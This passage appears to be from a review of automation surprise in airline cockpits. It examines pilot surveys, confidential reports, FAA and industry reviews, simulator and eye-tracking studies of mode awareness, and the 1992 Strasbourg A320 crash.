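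Pilots in the survey also reported noticing the problem themselves almost 18 times as often as they reported a colleague noticing it. This is odd, because when one pilot notices a problem and tells the other, both may later report it, one as a personal discovery and the other as a colleague's. If this usually happened, the two answers would be about equally common. Perhaps both pilots usually notice at once, or the one who was told does not count it as a surprise. Or perhaps pilots remember best the problems they caught. De Boer and Dekker mention selective memory and the wish to protect one's self-esteem as possible explanations, but call them "slightly far-fetched", which seems too dismissive.

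De Boer and Dekker report the causes of surprises as system malfunction (63%), wrong manual input (24%), lack of knowledge (19%), too much trust (12%) and lack of situation awareness (8%), but these percentages do not all have the same base. Pilots could tick more than one reason, and they gave 315 reasons for 180 surprises. The 38 mentions of too much trust are 12% of the reasons. The 63% for system malfunction must be a share of the surprises, because 63% of 315 would be more mentions than there were surprises. The figures for manual input and knowledge are almost certainly shares of the surprises too, since otherwise only about three reasons would be left for all the other answers on the form. The table gives every cause on both bases, with the counts marked "about" calculated from the percentages.

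| Cause of the last surprise | Mentions | Share of 315 reasons | Share of 180 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 36% | 63% |
| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 14% | 24% |
| Too much trust, or complacency | 38 | 12% | 21% |
| Lack of knowledge of aircraft systems | about 34 | 11% | 19% |
| Lack of situation awareness | 25 | 8% | 14% |

When both are calculated on the same base, too much trust ranks slightly above lack of knowledge instead of well below it. When pilots rate how often each factor plays a part in surprises generally, lack of knowledge scores slightly higher, at 3.1 compared with 2.9 for too much trust on a six-point scale.

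The case for sensemaking therefore depends on the answer "system malfunction", which de Boer and Dekker count as lack of understanding. They point out that a pilot who gives this answer might mean that the system did what its designers intended but not what the crew expected, that it worked as built but was poorly designed, or that it was broken. They argue that strict certification makes bad designs and broken parts unlikely, so most of these pilots must have had a wrong mental model.

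Even if faults are rare, they can easily explain a large share of surprises, because surprises are rare too. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reports that trained observers on 9,155 airline flights recorded a malfunction as a threat on about 20% of them. That figure covers every aircraft system and includes known defects with which an aircraft may legally fly, so it is not a failure rate for autopilots, but it is a reason not to assume that a pilot who reports a malfunction is mistaken. Some of the pilots who reported one surely were, given how often pilots explained surprises wrongly in the study by Mauro and colleagues. The questionnaire's answers cannot show which ones, and de Boer and Dekker call for research into individual cases.

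The result on trust is more convincing. Of the 180 pilots, 106 (59%) said their trust had not changed, and only 17 (9%) chose a score in the upper half of the scale. If anything, the question encouraged pilots to report lost trust, since it began by stating that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy. Because 63% of pilots blamed a malfunction and 59% lost no trust, at least 39 or so must have blamed a malfunction without losing trust. This counts against an objection that a defender of the complacency theory could raise, that trust should fall only when the automation fails and not when a pilot has pressed the wrong button.

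Still, this is only limited evidence against the theory. Parasuraman and Manzey had said only that a single failure may reduce trust considerably, and 41% of the pilots reported some loss of trust. The significance tests add little, because they compare the answers with an even spread across the options, which neither account predicts. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that nobody has established a strong link between how much people say they trust automation and how seldom they check it. Pilots' stated trust may therefore reveal little about how closely they monitor the automation.

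### Confidential reports

Pilots can also describe an event to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of Norman's fuel leak example. These reports contain details that accident investigators often cannot recover, such as what the pilot intended, decided and did. *Advanced Cockpit Technology In the Real World* (Orlady, 1991) describes a NASA project in which researchers telephoned pilots who had reported events in advanced aircraft and asked them a prepared set of questions, while keeping the reports anonymous.

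The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group searched the system by keyword for reports from the years up to 2007 and studied 734 of them in detail. A factor analysis, which looks for features that tend to occur together, sorted most of the variation into three groups:

- errors in programming the FMS, when a clearance was complex or did not fit the automation, often under time pressure;
- malfunctions that made it hard for the crew to understand or predict what the system would do to the flight path;
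- events involving the autopilot, flight director and mode control panel, usually with poor mode awareness and usually in climb or descent.

Only the last group resembles Palmer's case. The malfunctions included failed inertial reference units, the sensors that supply an aircraft's attitude and position, so some surprises began with bad data rather than a misunderstood mode. The pilots' misunderstandings ranged from particular vertical modes to what happens when the FMS drops a point from the route.

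These reports cannot show how often surprises happen, because pilots choose whether to report, they write from memory, and the system has no record of uneventful flights. The keyword search also picks up some reports and misses others. Even the share of reports that mention a problem can mislead. Deviations to the left or right of the route appeared in almost 60% of the 734 reports, far more than the working group expected. When the group plotted them by month, it found a peak beginning around October 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth were introducing departure routes that crews fly with the FMS. Both airports withdrew the routes to sort out the problems. A good part of the 60% may therefore come from the introduction of these routes at two airports.

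### What the FAA team heard in 1996

The FAA formed its human factors team after an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya in 1994, killing 264 people. The team covered highly automated airliners from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker. It read accident reports, confidential reports and research papers, and met airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations and researchers, but carried out no studies of its own.

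The team called automation surprises "a too-frequent occurrence" and said it had heard this at every meeting with airlines and pilots' organizations. It also heard concern about mode awareness on every aircraft it studied. Many crews had trouble with the difference between controlling speed with the nose and with the engines, though they use the same principle when flying by hand. The FMS's vertical modes were generally considered the hardest to understand, yet some airlines taught them very little and left pilots to learn them on passenger flights.

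The 1996 review is good evidence that the problem was widespread, but it does not show how often the problem occurred. The review team thought the usual measure of safety, accidents per million departures, was too coarse to help. That rate had stayed at two or three for about twenty years, and the team doubted that it could show the effect of a change such as a better training course. Yet people repeatedly told the team that a feature must be safe because it had not caused an accident.

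The Dutch estimate helps show why that argument fails. One surprise in 110 flights is about 9,000 per million flights. The Dutch pilots flew two decades later, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests several thousand surprises for every accident of any kind. A design could confuse crews regularly for years before an accident exposed it. The FAA team therefore wanted the industry to collect and share data on errors and incidents. Major US airlines had planned to start exchanging such data on January 22, 1996, but did not, mainly because of worries about legal liability.

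### How the 2013 review counted

By 2013, the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had updated the FAA review with much more data: 26 accidents, 20 major incidents (events that a formal board investigated but that fell short of an accident), the 734 confidential reports and summaries from the 9,155 observed flights. It also interviewed eleven operators, six manufacturers and a training organization. The report's covering letter gives totals of 29 findings and 18 recommendations, but the summary lists only 28 findings.

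Small teams from the group read each accident and incident report and filled in an online form with a long list of possible problems. The members of a team had to agree on every entry. They accepted what the original investigators or pilots had written and did not reanalyze the events. One event could count under many headings. These are the shares for the headings closest to automation surprise:

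| What the reviewers recorded | Accidents (26) | Major incidents (20) | Pilots' reports (734) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation behaved in an unexpected or unexplained way | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Displays did not help pilots predict what would come next | 27% | 30% | 4% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |

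The group included an accident only if it involved control of the aircraft's path or energy, which left out, for example, collisions and near misses caused by aircraft straying onto runways. It warned that its percentages do not represent how often anything happens in accidents generally, so the 46% does not mean that surprises play a part in nearly half of all airline accidents. The 46% also represents only 12 accidents, and one more or less would change it by almost four percentage points. The heading can include automation that was faulty as well as automation that the crew had misunderstood.

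The contrast between the first two rows is still informative. Pilots often reported that the automation had behaved strangely, but their reports seldom showed that they had misunderstood it. Official boards found poor understanding much more often in the accidents. Poor understanding may play a larger part in accidents, or pilots may rarely recognize it in themselves, since someone with a wrong mental model will tend to blame the system. The second possibility would support de Boer and Dekker's reading of "system malfunction", though overconfidence also appears much more often than poor understanding in the same column.

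The group's figures for mode errors conflict. The main text says that mode selection errors were cited in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven, but an appendix says that the reviewers identified only two, and none in the major incidents. The difference may have arisen because the coding form had two similar entries, one for selecting a mode incorrectly and one for a "mode selection error", though the report doesn't say so. The appendix adds that investigators may not have had the data to detect such errors. A flight recorder can show which mode was active, but not which mode the captain believed was active.

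The observed flights avoid some of these problems because the observers also recorded uneventful flights. Failures to cross-check the automation were more than twice as common in the accidents as on these flights. In about 2,200 narratives about crews who had used automation notably well or badly, the choice and handling of modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings for takeoff and climb, and also for descent to landing. Crews who called out and checked every mode as the rules required still got confused at times. Those who avoided confusion had gone beyond the required procedures by thinking ahead and discussing what the modes would do. An observer in the cockpit can see this preparation, but even a trained observer would miss a wrong belief that a pilot never voices.

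Between 1996 and 2013, manufacturers changed some displays and airlines emphasized mode awareness more, in some cases by having pilots call out every mode change. The working group judged these measures only partially successful. Operators still described uncommanded mode changes as common, and several thought they had stressed the mode labels so heavily that pilots paid too little attention to where the aircraft was going. The group recommended better training and procedures in the near term, and in the longer term fewer and simpler modes with better feedback when they change. The FAA team had already asked for better feedback in 1996.

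The surveys and the 2013 review agree, but they are not wholly independent, because Sarter and Woods were both members of the review group. However, the group also included Boeing and Airbus employees, who had less reason to want to find that their companies' cockpits confuse pilots.

### From surprise to dependence

The 2013 review devoted much more space to another concern, that pilots rely too much on automation and lose the skill to fly without it. More than 60% of the accidents it examined involved manual handling errors. Some airlines told crews to use automation whenever possible, and the working group thought this could weaken their flying skills and make them rely on automation even more.

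A working group of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, concluded that training and guidance had not kept up with cockpit technology. Massy-Beresford and Broderick report in *ICAO Study* that the group found many pilots too dependent on automated systems and weak in basic hand-flying. A paper for ICAO's assembly recommended that states identify automation dependency and act to reduce it, and proposed a permanent panel on training and licensing. That panel now exists, and Straume (2026), in *Participation in ICAO Personnel Training and Licensing Panel (PTLP)*, lists automation dependency and ways to reduce it among the subjects the panel is reviewing.

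Dependence on automation and automation surprise are different problems, though they overlap. A pilot can know which mode is active and still be unable to fly the aircraft well when the autopilot disconnects, and a skilled hand-flyer can misread an annunciator. More practice at manual flying would help a surprised crew recover, but it would not help them notice a mode change sooner. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, asks for remedies to both problems in *Crew Awareness of Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path Energy*: robust training, clear indications of what each system is doing, and controls that let pilots override or disconnect it instantly.

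## What pilots know and where they look: simulator experiments

Surveys and accident files tend to miss wrong beliefs that pilots never notice. In a simulator, an experimenter can set up a mode change, see whether the pilot reacts, and ask what the pilot expects the aircraft to do next. Early experiments mostly tested what pilots knew about the automation. Later ones also used eye trackers to record where pilots looked and for how long.

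### An hour in a 737-300

Sarter and Woods built their experiment around the problems airline pilots had described in their survey. Twenty pilots each flew a 60-minute trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator made for practising with the Boeing 737-300's flight management system. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft and had no glass-cockpit hours.

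An instructor in the other seat acted as both the second pilot and the air traffic controller, so no pilot flew with a normal crew partner. An observer sat behind them, noted what the pilot did and introduced failures. Some tests were events the pilot had to deal with, such as a changed clearance or a lost radio signal. Others were questions the experimenters asked during quiet stretches, without stopping the flight.

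The pilots were good at routine work. Fewer than six of the 20 had any difficulty changing the route, building a holding pattern, setting up an instrument approach or entering altitude restrictions. But on each of seven other tasks, more than 14 pilots made at least one mistake. Three of these tasks tested whether pilots knew what the system was doing or would do next, and four tested whether they knew how its modes worked.

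### Stopping at 40 knots

The clearest example is a rejected takeoff, in which the pilot gives up the takeoff and brakes to a stop. What the pilot has to do depends on the autothrottle's mode, which changes during the takeoff run:

| Stage | Thrust label | What the autothrottle does | If the pilot pulls the levers back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | ARM | Waits while the pilot moves the levers forward and presses the takeoff button | They stay back |
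| Up to 64 knots | N1 | Drives the levers to takeoff thrust | They move forward again |
| From 64 knots | THR HOLD | Leaves the levers where they are | They stay back |

Below 64 knots, a pilot who wants to stop must disconnect the autothrottle as well as pull the levers back. Otherwise the autothrottle will increase thrust toward the takeoff setting again while the pilot is trying to brake.

Just before takeoff, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots, stressing the speed. Sixteen of the 20 gave a sequence that would work above 64 knots: levers back, reverse thrust, brakes. When the experimenters then asked whether they would also disconnect the autothrottle, three realized they had missed that step. Two others weren't sure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, "just in case". The other four pilots had disconnected the autothrottle without prompting,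 but one thought this was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

This is a mode error in the strict sense, but the 16 pilots only described what they would do; they did not try to stop an aircraft. A pilot whose hand was still on the levers would feel them move and might well hold them back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to be ready for it. The sample is also small: if the 20 were a random sample of 737-300 pilots, the true share who would leave out the step could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. They were volunteers, so even that range is a rough guide, but chance is unlikely to explain the result.

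The annunciator should help here, since N1 and THR HOLD mark the two stages. When asked which labels they expected during the takeoff run, five pilots named both, nine only N1, three only THR HOLD, and three neither. So 12 of the 20 did not mention THR HOLD, the label that shows when they can move the levers freely. Only one pilot predicted the whole sequence of labels.

### Getting out of an approach

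Late in the flight, with the autopilot following the radio beams to the runway, the experimenters asked how to leave approach mode if a controller ordered a new heading and altitude because of other traffic. There were three ways to do it:

- press the go-around buttons on the thrust levers;
- switch off the autopilot and both flight directors;
- retune the navigation radio.

Three pilots knew all three ways to switch off approach mode, and three knew two of them. Seven knew none. The remaining seven offered at least one method that would work and at least one that would not. Six pilots thought that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off, and five thought that selecting another pitch mode, such as altitude hold, would do so. These guesses are sensible, and several would be right in other modes. Pilots are used to leaving heading mode, for instance, by selecting another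 mode. But when a controller orders a turn to avoid a collision, a pilot has no time to try one button after another.

Three of the trainees and five of the experienced pilots had an automation surprise during the approach itself. The 737-300 would start down the beam only if the pilot had first selected a lower altitude on the mode control panel. These eight engaged approach mode without doing so, and the aircraft stayed level.

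At about 3,000 feet, the experimenters cut the glideslope, the beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and flight director bars vanished from the main display, and the aircraft kept descending at its current rate. The only warning flag appeared on the standby attitude indicator. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the main display. At a normal descent rate of around 800 feet per minute, an aircraft at 3,000 feet reaches the ground in less than four minutes, so these pilots must have flown much of the remaining approach without the guidance they thought they had. The experimenters did not time them, however. The percentages that Sarter and Woods give for the follow-up questions (54%, 15% and 23%) fit 13 pilots and could not come from 20, so some pilots probably never answered.

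Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol is a poor way to signal a fault. The captain Palmer described also had only an empty window to warn him.

### Inert knowledge

Some pilots knew the relevant fact and still did not use it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that a person can recite something but doesn't think of it when it matters. They count the three pilots who remembered the autothrottle after a direct question as an example. These pilots understood how it behaves during takeoff, but their plan for stopping did not include it. Training that only presents facts about the system would not fix this, because they already had the facts. They would need to practise using those facts in the situations where they apply.

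Three pilots are weak evidence, though, and anyone asked "Would you also disconnect the autothrottle?" can guess that the answer is yes. Most of the failures in the experiment look like ordinary ignorance rather than inert knowledge, since 13 of the 20 pilots did not understand how the autothrottle works during takeoff.

The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three of the knowledge tasks. One was predicting what happens when a pilot selects too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, which all six trainees and five of the 14 experienced pilots got wrong. The experienced group was also better at remembering to switch on a mode after entering a new target. Five of the six trainees forgot at least once, nine times in all, while two of the experienced pilots forgot once each. But regular airline flying had not taught most of the experienced pilots how to stop at 40 knots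 or leave an approach, probably because they hardly ever had to. With groups this small, the experiment could detect only large differences.

Sarter and Woods also thought that trainees chose the highest level of automation regardless of the situation, whereas experienced pilots adapted. Their figures don't support this. Most trainees did use the FMS to join a radio course shortly after takeoff, when the mode control panel would have been quicker. But all six trainees chose the simpler panel mode for a climb at low altitude, and five chose it for an unplanned descent from cruise, where most of the experienced pilots used the FMS.

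The pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. In Sarter and Woods's survey, fewer than half of 737-300 pilots agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand, but most pilots in the simulator failed several of the tests. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can go for years without noticing such gaps by relying on a few methods they understand well and switching to simpler modes when things get complicated. If pilots don't notice their gaps, surveys understate how many pilots have them. The comparison is a little unfair to the pilots because Sarter and Woods picked situations likely to cause trouble, and a pilot who understands everything used on an ordinary flight can still fail a test of rare situations.

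### When the system has more authority

Researchers next ran a full-mission simulation with pilots of the Airbus A320, a more autonomous aircraft. The pilots still made mode errors and were surprised by the automation. The more advanced system also created more situations in which they could intervene too late, or not at all, when it was doing something undesirable.

These are errors of omission, in which the pilot fails to act, as opposed to errors of commission, in which the pilot does something wrong. The 737-300 pilots who forgot to switch on a mode also made errors of omission, but their aircraft carried on as before. On an aircraft whose automation has more authority, the system may already be making a change that the pilot did not intend, and the pilot has to notice and stop it.

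The researchers suggested higher autonomy and tighter coupling as possible reasons. In a tightly coupled system, one change sets off others. For example, selecting a lower altitude during capture puts an Airbus into open descent. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two experiments differed in their aircraft, pilots and scenarios as well as in how much authority the automation had.

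### Two and a half percent

None of this shows whether the pilots had been looking at the annunciator. In *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) asked whether monitoring breaks down because pilots scan their displays poorly or because they don't know enough about the system to expect the right things. Mumaw, then at Boeing, had just finished collecting data on this question with a team from NASA and the University of Illinois that included Sarter and Wickens.

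The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all flying only the Boeing 747-400 at the time. They wore eye trackers during an hour-long flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator without motion, then took a test of their mental models. An experimenter played the second pilot. The scenario included a late change of runway, a controller's instruction that took the aircraft off its programmed route, and a new cruise altitude.

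The pilots spent an average of 2.5% of the time looking at the annunciator, according to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024). Their glances at it lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for the other instruments on the same display. This works out to about one glance every 16 seconds. Pilots may have gone longer without checking a particular part of the annunciator, because it has three fields and the glances were probably unevenly spread.

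When a mode changes on the 747-400, a green box surrounds the new label for ten seconds. The researchers checked whether pilots looked at the label within 20 seconds of each change. Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report how often they did not:

| Kind of mode change | No look within 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Pilot selected the mode | 34% |
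| System changed mode, as the pilot could expect | 31% |
| System changed mode, less expectedly | 40% |

The magazine AeroSafety World (2008) quoted Boeing researchers as finding that 30–40% of mode changes "go undetected" despite the green box. That figure probably comes from these measurements, and if so it overstates them, because a pilot who selects a mode without checking the label has skipped a verification step but may still know which mode is active.

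The results do not fit well with part of the three-condition account, in which a recent command gives the pilot a reason to check the annunciator. Pilots checked modes they had just selected no more often than modes that changed automatically in an expected way. A command may still protect against surprise because the pilot knows that something should have changed, but apparently not by prompting the pilot to look at the annunciator. Pilots most often missed the least expected changes, for which a look would have been most useful.

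### Looking without noticing

Three times during the flight, the experimenters replaced a label on the annunciator with one that made no sense for that phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. The aircraft kept flying normally. Eleven pilots looked at the wrong label the first time, and ten did so each of the other two times. A pilot said that the label was wrong in only one of those 31 cases.

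The pilots may have looked at the label without taking it in, but Mumaw and colleagues point out that they may instead have read it and not understood the mode well enough to know that it was wrong. Some may also have dismissed it as a simulator fault, since the altitude, speed and path all looked right. Because the false label had no consequences, it is a weak test of whether pilots would catch a real error.

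The change of cruise altitude is better evidence because the mode was real and had consequences. When a pilot entered the new altitude, the system switched to VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the altitude in the panel window. The aircraft would then fly past the point where it should start descending, unless the pilot first returned it to VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the programmed path. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was back in VNAV PTH in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the VNAV ALT label and done nothing. The other seven either never looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why it hadn't.

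Looking at the annunciator more often would therefore probably not have helped at least nine pilots. This supports the sensemaking account over one based purely on neglect. It also limits what the "green box" approach can achieve, because drawing attention to the letters VNAV ALT is of little use to a pilot who doesn't know what the mode will do at the top of the descent.

Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a fixation, when the eyes rest on something, does not prove awareness. A pilot's mind can wander. Flight Safety Foundation describes an experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler in which 18 pilots flew an arrival to New York in a 747-400 simulator and had to say from time to time what they were thinking about. They sometimes thought about a holiday or a family matter while looking at the displays, although they seemed able to suppress this when they expected a short and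 important period of monitoring. Pilots may also be listening to a complicated radio message, or may see only what they expect to see. In a well-known experiment, almost half the people following the action in a video did not notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it.

Eye tracking can also miss changes that pilots notice in peripheral vision, especially movement, because it doesn't record these as looks. Small letters are much harder to read this way, so pilots probably noticed few of the mode changes they didn't look at directly, but a pilot might notice a green box appear and work out what it meant.

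Mumaw and Billman therefore recommend combining eye tracking with evidence of what pilots do, what they say to each other, and what they know about the mode when asked. They describe the right action at the right time as perhaps the "gold standard", because the pilot must usually have seen the mode, understood it and predicted its effect. But a pilot can also do the right thing from habit, like the one who would have disconnected the autothrottle without knowing why.

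### What pilots look at instead

In an Airbus A340 simulator, Huettig and colleagues found that pilots spent 4.7% of their time looking at the mode annunciator and much more looking at altitude, speed and the artificial horizon. Diez and colleagues interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots several times during simulated flights and asked what the displays had shown. According to Sarter, the pilots remembered altitude, speed and position accurately. They could usually say whether some mode was engaged, but they often did not remember which one, especially with the variants of VNAV. They had looked 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they remembered, which suggests that a 0.4-second glance at a mode label may often be too short for pilots to remember it well. However, the study included only five pilots, and the difference was only a trend.

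Pilots have good reasons to watch the aircraft's behaviour first. Altitude and speed show what is happening whatever the mode, and pilots learn to scan these instruments from their first lessons, usually with the artificial horizon at the centre. Mumaw and colleagues had never met a pilot who reported being taught the best way to monitor a modern flight deck. The altimeter, however, can't reveal a mode that will matter later. In the cruise, an aircraft in VNAV ALT behaves exactly like one in VNAV PTH until the point where it should descend.

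The time pilots spend looking at the annunciator also varies with the phase of flight. Across the studies that Mumaw and colleagues compared, pilots looked at it for between 2% and 5% of the time during approaches flown by the autopilot. In one study, A320 pilots looked at it for 16% of the time during a go-around, when a crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Pilots apparently look at the mode labels much more when they expect the modes to change, so they are most likely to miss changes they do not expect.

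### Calling out a mode before reading it

At airlines that require pilots to call out mode changes, pilots are supposed to read the new label before saying it aloud. Björklund and colleagues tested how crews follow this rule in a 2006 study. Six crews flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with the displays of a newer 737. Each crew made the trip twice so that each pilot flew once and monitored once. Every flight ended with a glideslope failure that forced a go-around.

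The modes changed 521 times over the 12 flights, and the crews called out only 146 of the changes, or 28%. The pilot spoke before looking at the annunciator in 114 of these callouts and looked first, as the rule requires, in only 32. Pilots who spoke first were presumably announcing the mode they had selected or expected. The other pilot learns from such a callout what the speaker believes the mode to be. The rule is meant to reveal any difference between that belief and the real mode, which a callout made before looking can't do. It may also do harm if the other pilot takes it as confirmation.

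Björklund and colleagues had eye-tracking data for 418 of the mode changes. Pilots looked at the new label within 10 seconds in 47% of these cases and after 10 to 20 seconds in 13%. They did not look in time in the remaining 40%. As in the 747-400 experiment, it made no significant difference whether the pilot or the system had changed the mode.

The 40% must be a figure for individual pilots, not the share of mode changes that neither pilot checked, because the monitoring pilots alone checked 65% of the changes, and the flying pilots checked 56%. If the two looked independently, both would miss only about 15%. This is partly why an airliner has two pilots, but the second pilot helps only if they don't both overlook the same things at the same time.

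### Two pilots, one scan

*Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) gave reason to doubt that independence. Jarvis tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 crews from two large UK airlines as they flew arrivals to London Heathrow in a full-motion 737-400 simulator. Each pilot took each role twice, once with the autopilot on and once with the flying pilot steering by hand. The table shows how long, on average, pilots looked at the two main displays, in seconds out of 375.

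| Pilot and display | Flown by hand | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 | 50.5 |

When the autopilot was on, the flying pilot looked far less at the attitude display, which shows pitch and bank, and more at the navigation display. The monitoring pilot's attention shifted the same way instead of compensating with a closer watch on attitude, so the two pilots divided their time between these displays in almost the same way. Jarvis calls this parallel monitoring, and it means both pilots are likely to neglect the same information.

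Both pilots were mostly doing what the task seemed to require. While the autopilot holds the attitude steady, it is more useful to check where the aircraft is going than to check its attitude. But UK guidance tells pilots to monitor the instruments just as they would when flying by hand, which Jarvis thinks may be unrealistic. The experiment can't show whether parallel monitoring is dangerous, because it contained no emergencies and Jarvis did not test whether crews missed anything. The analysis also did not cover the annunciator, so the 15% estimate for mode changes might still be about right.

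Jarvis also objects to how investigators use the word "monitoring". Investigators who call a crew's monitoring inadequate usually know only that the pilots failed to notice something, and have no record of where they were looking. This is close to Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about complacency. Statistics on monitoring can also mislead. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reported inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents in which the crew's actions had played a part. Sarter gives what is apparently the same finding as more than 80% of accidents, without that restriction.

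### What newer experiments add

Much of this evidence comes from aircraft designed in the 1980s, and there are few experiments. In a 2024 review, Sarter found only 20 eye-tracking studies of pilots worth including, and five of them had data on how pilots monitor the automation. Most recorded only one of the two pilots.

One of the five, Dill and Young (2015), used a more modern flight deck. Ten airline crews flew a mix of 40 different approaches in a NASA research simulator, with bad weather, equipment failures and unexpected clearances. The flying pilot looked at the annunciator once every 9.5 seconds on average and the monitoring pilot once every 4.1 seconds, much more often than the 747-400 pilots did. At least one pilot was looking at it for about 12% of the flight. These figures imply that the monitoring pilot's glances were still short, lasting about half a second or less on average.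 Looks of more than eight seconds were rare and happened when pilots seemed unsure what a label meant.

This revises the view that pilots hardly ever look at the modes, at least for a busy approach with two people watching. It is consistent with the finding that pilots often miss particular changes, because Dill and Young's averages do not show whether anyone looked when it mattered. The 747-400 figures also cover a whole flight, including the cruise, when little happens.

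Torron, Jamal and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment in which 19 pilots in a 737-700 simulator faced 15 monitoring challenges over four scenarios, such as meeting the restrictions at a point on the route and extending the flaps. Zaal reports in *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* that the pilots who succeeded had looked more at the displays that held the relevant information and adapted their scan more to each problem. This fits Mumaw's early suspicion that monitoring depends heavily on knowledge, since a pilot has to know what could go wrong to know where to look. But the result is a correlation, and a pilot who looks at the right display by chance will also do better. The researchers wrongly predicted that pilots would concentrate less on the main flight display with the flight director off. On two final approaches, pilots concentrated less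 on that display with the flight director on.

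## Accidents in which crews misread what the autopilot was doing

Official investigations describe crews misreading the automatic systems in three airline crashes, at Strasbourg in 1992, Nagoya in 1994 and San Francisco in 2013. In each case the systems most likely did what their settings required, but the crew misunderstood either the settings or how to override them. In the crashes at Cali and Amsterdam and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the systems were instead using wrong data or had a function the crew did not know about.

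### Strasbourg, 1992: 3.3 degrees or 3,300 feet per minute

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain while descending toward Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) centres on the aircraft's descent, which began at the right place but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800, and which the crew did not correct.

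Both pilots were new to the A320, the captain with about 160 hours on it and the co-pilot with about 60. The captain had planned an approach in which a radio beam guides the descent, but the controller warned that it would mean a delay. The captain agreed to a different approach, in which pilots steer by a radio beacon and manage the descent themselves, checking their height at set distances. He worked out the descent angle from the chart and gave it in his briefing as 3.3 degrees.

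An A320 pilot can set a descent as either an angle or a vertical speed. The two settings share one knob and one display window, as in the cockpit that Sarter and Woods described. At the time, the window showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". Each click of the knob changed the setting by 0.1 degrees or 100 feet per minute, so either value took 33 clicks, just over one full turn.

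These two commands produce very different descents. At a ground speed of 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 15,190 feet a minute (150 × 6,076 ÷ 60). A 3.3-degree descent at that speed loses about 880 feet per minute (15,190 × tan 3.3°). A descent of 3,300 feet per minute has an angle of about 12 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 3,300 ÷ 15,190, or 0.217). The A320 was flying faster, at about 190 knots, but into a headwind, and it hit the mountain on a path of about 11 degrees.

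A single button on the panel switched the vertical and steering modes together, pairing vertical speed with heading, and descent angle with track, the aircraft's direction over the ground. Air Inter's procedure was to select track and angle before the turn toward the runway. But the controller was giving the crew headings to fly, and the Commission thought the captain might have delayed the change to make those instructions easier to follow. The button was in the middle of the panel, some distance from the knob. An identical button right next to the knob changed the altitude display to metres.

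The Commission reconstructed the descent as follows, with times in UTC.

| Time | What the crew did | What the aircraft did | What showed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:19:39 | Captain started the descent | Began descending, with 3,300 feet per minute as its target | Vertical speed label on the annunciator; probably "-33" in the window |
| About 18:19:57 | Co-pilot confirmed that the landing gear was down | Passed 2,000 feet per minute | Vertical speed needle at the end of its scale, in amber |
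| 18:20:09 | Captain extended the airbrakes to slow down | Held 3,300 feet per minute with the engines at idle | Speed of 192 knots and rising; nose well below the horizon |
| 18:20:19 | Neither pilot called out the height check due at 9 nautical miles | Was about 550 feet below the minimum for that point | Altimeter and distance display |
| 18:20:21 | Captain remarked on watching the descent; co-pilot reported on the course | Kept descending | The same instruments |
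| 18:20:36 | No recorded reaction | Came within 200 feet of the ground | Automatic voice call of "two hundred" |
| 18:20:37 | No attempt to climb | Hit the mountain | |

The descent lasted 58 seconds, and nothing on the recordings shows that either pilot understood what was wrong. The altimeter would not have helped at first, because the aircraft did not drop below the correct path until 26 seconds into the descent. The vertical speed needle had turned amber several seconds before that.

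### Three explanations for one number

The Commission could not establish why the autopilot was following that command. Its investigators drew a tree of possible causes and eliminated the branches that the recordings, wreckage and tests contradicted. They kept three explanations:

- the captain thought the autopilot was in the angle mode, because he had forgotten to change modes or had pressed the wrong button;
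- he knew it was in vertical speed mode, but dialled the number from his briefing without thinking about the units;
- the panel malfunctioned, because of a faulty mode button or because it passed on a corrupted value.

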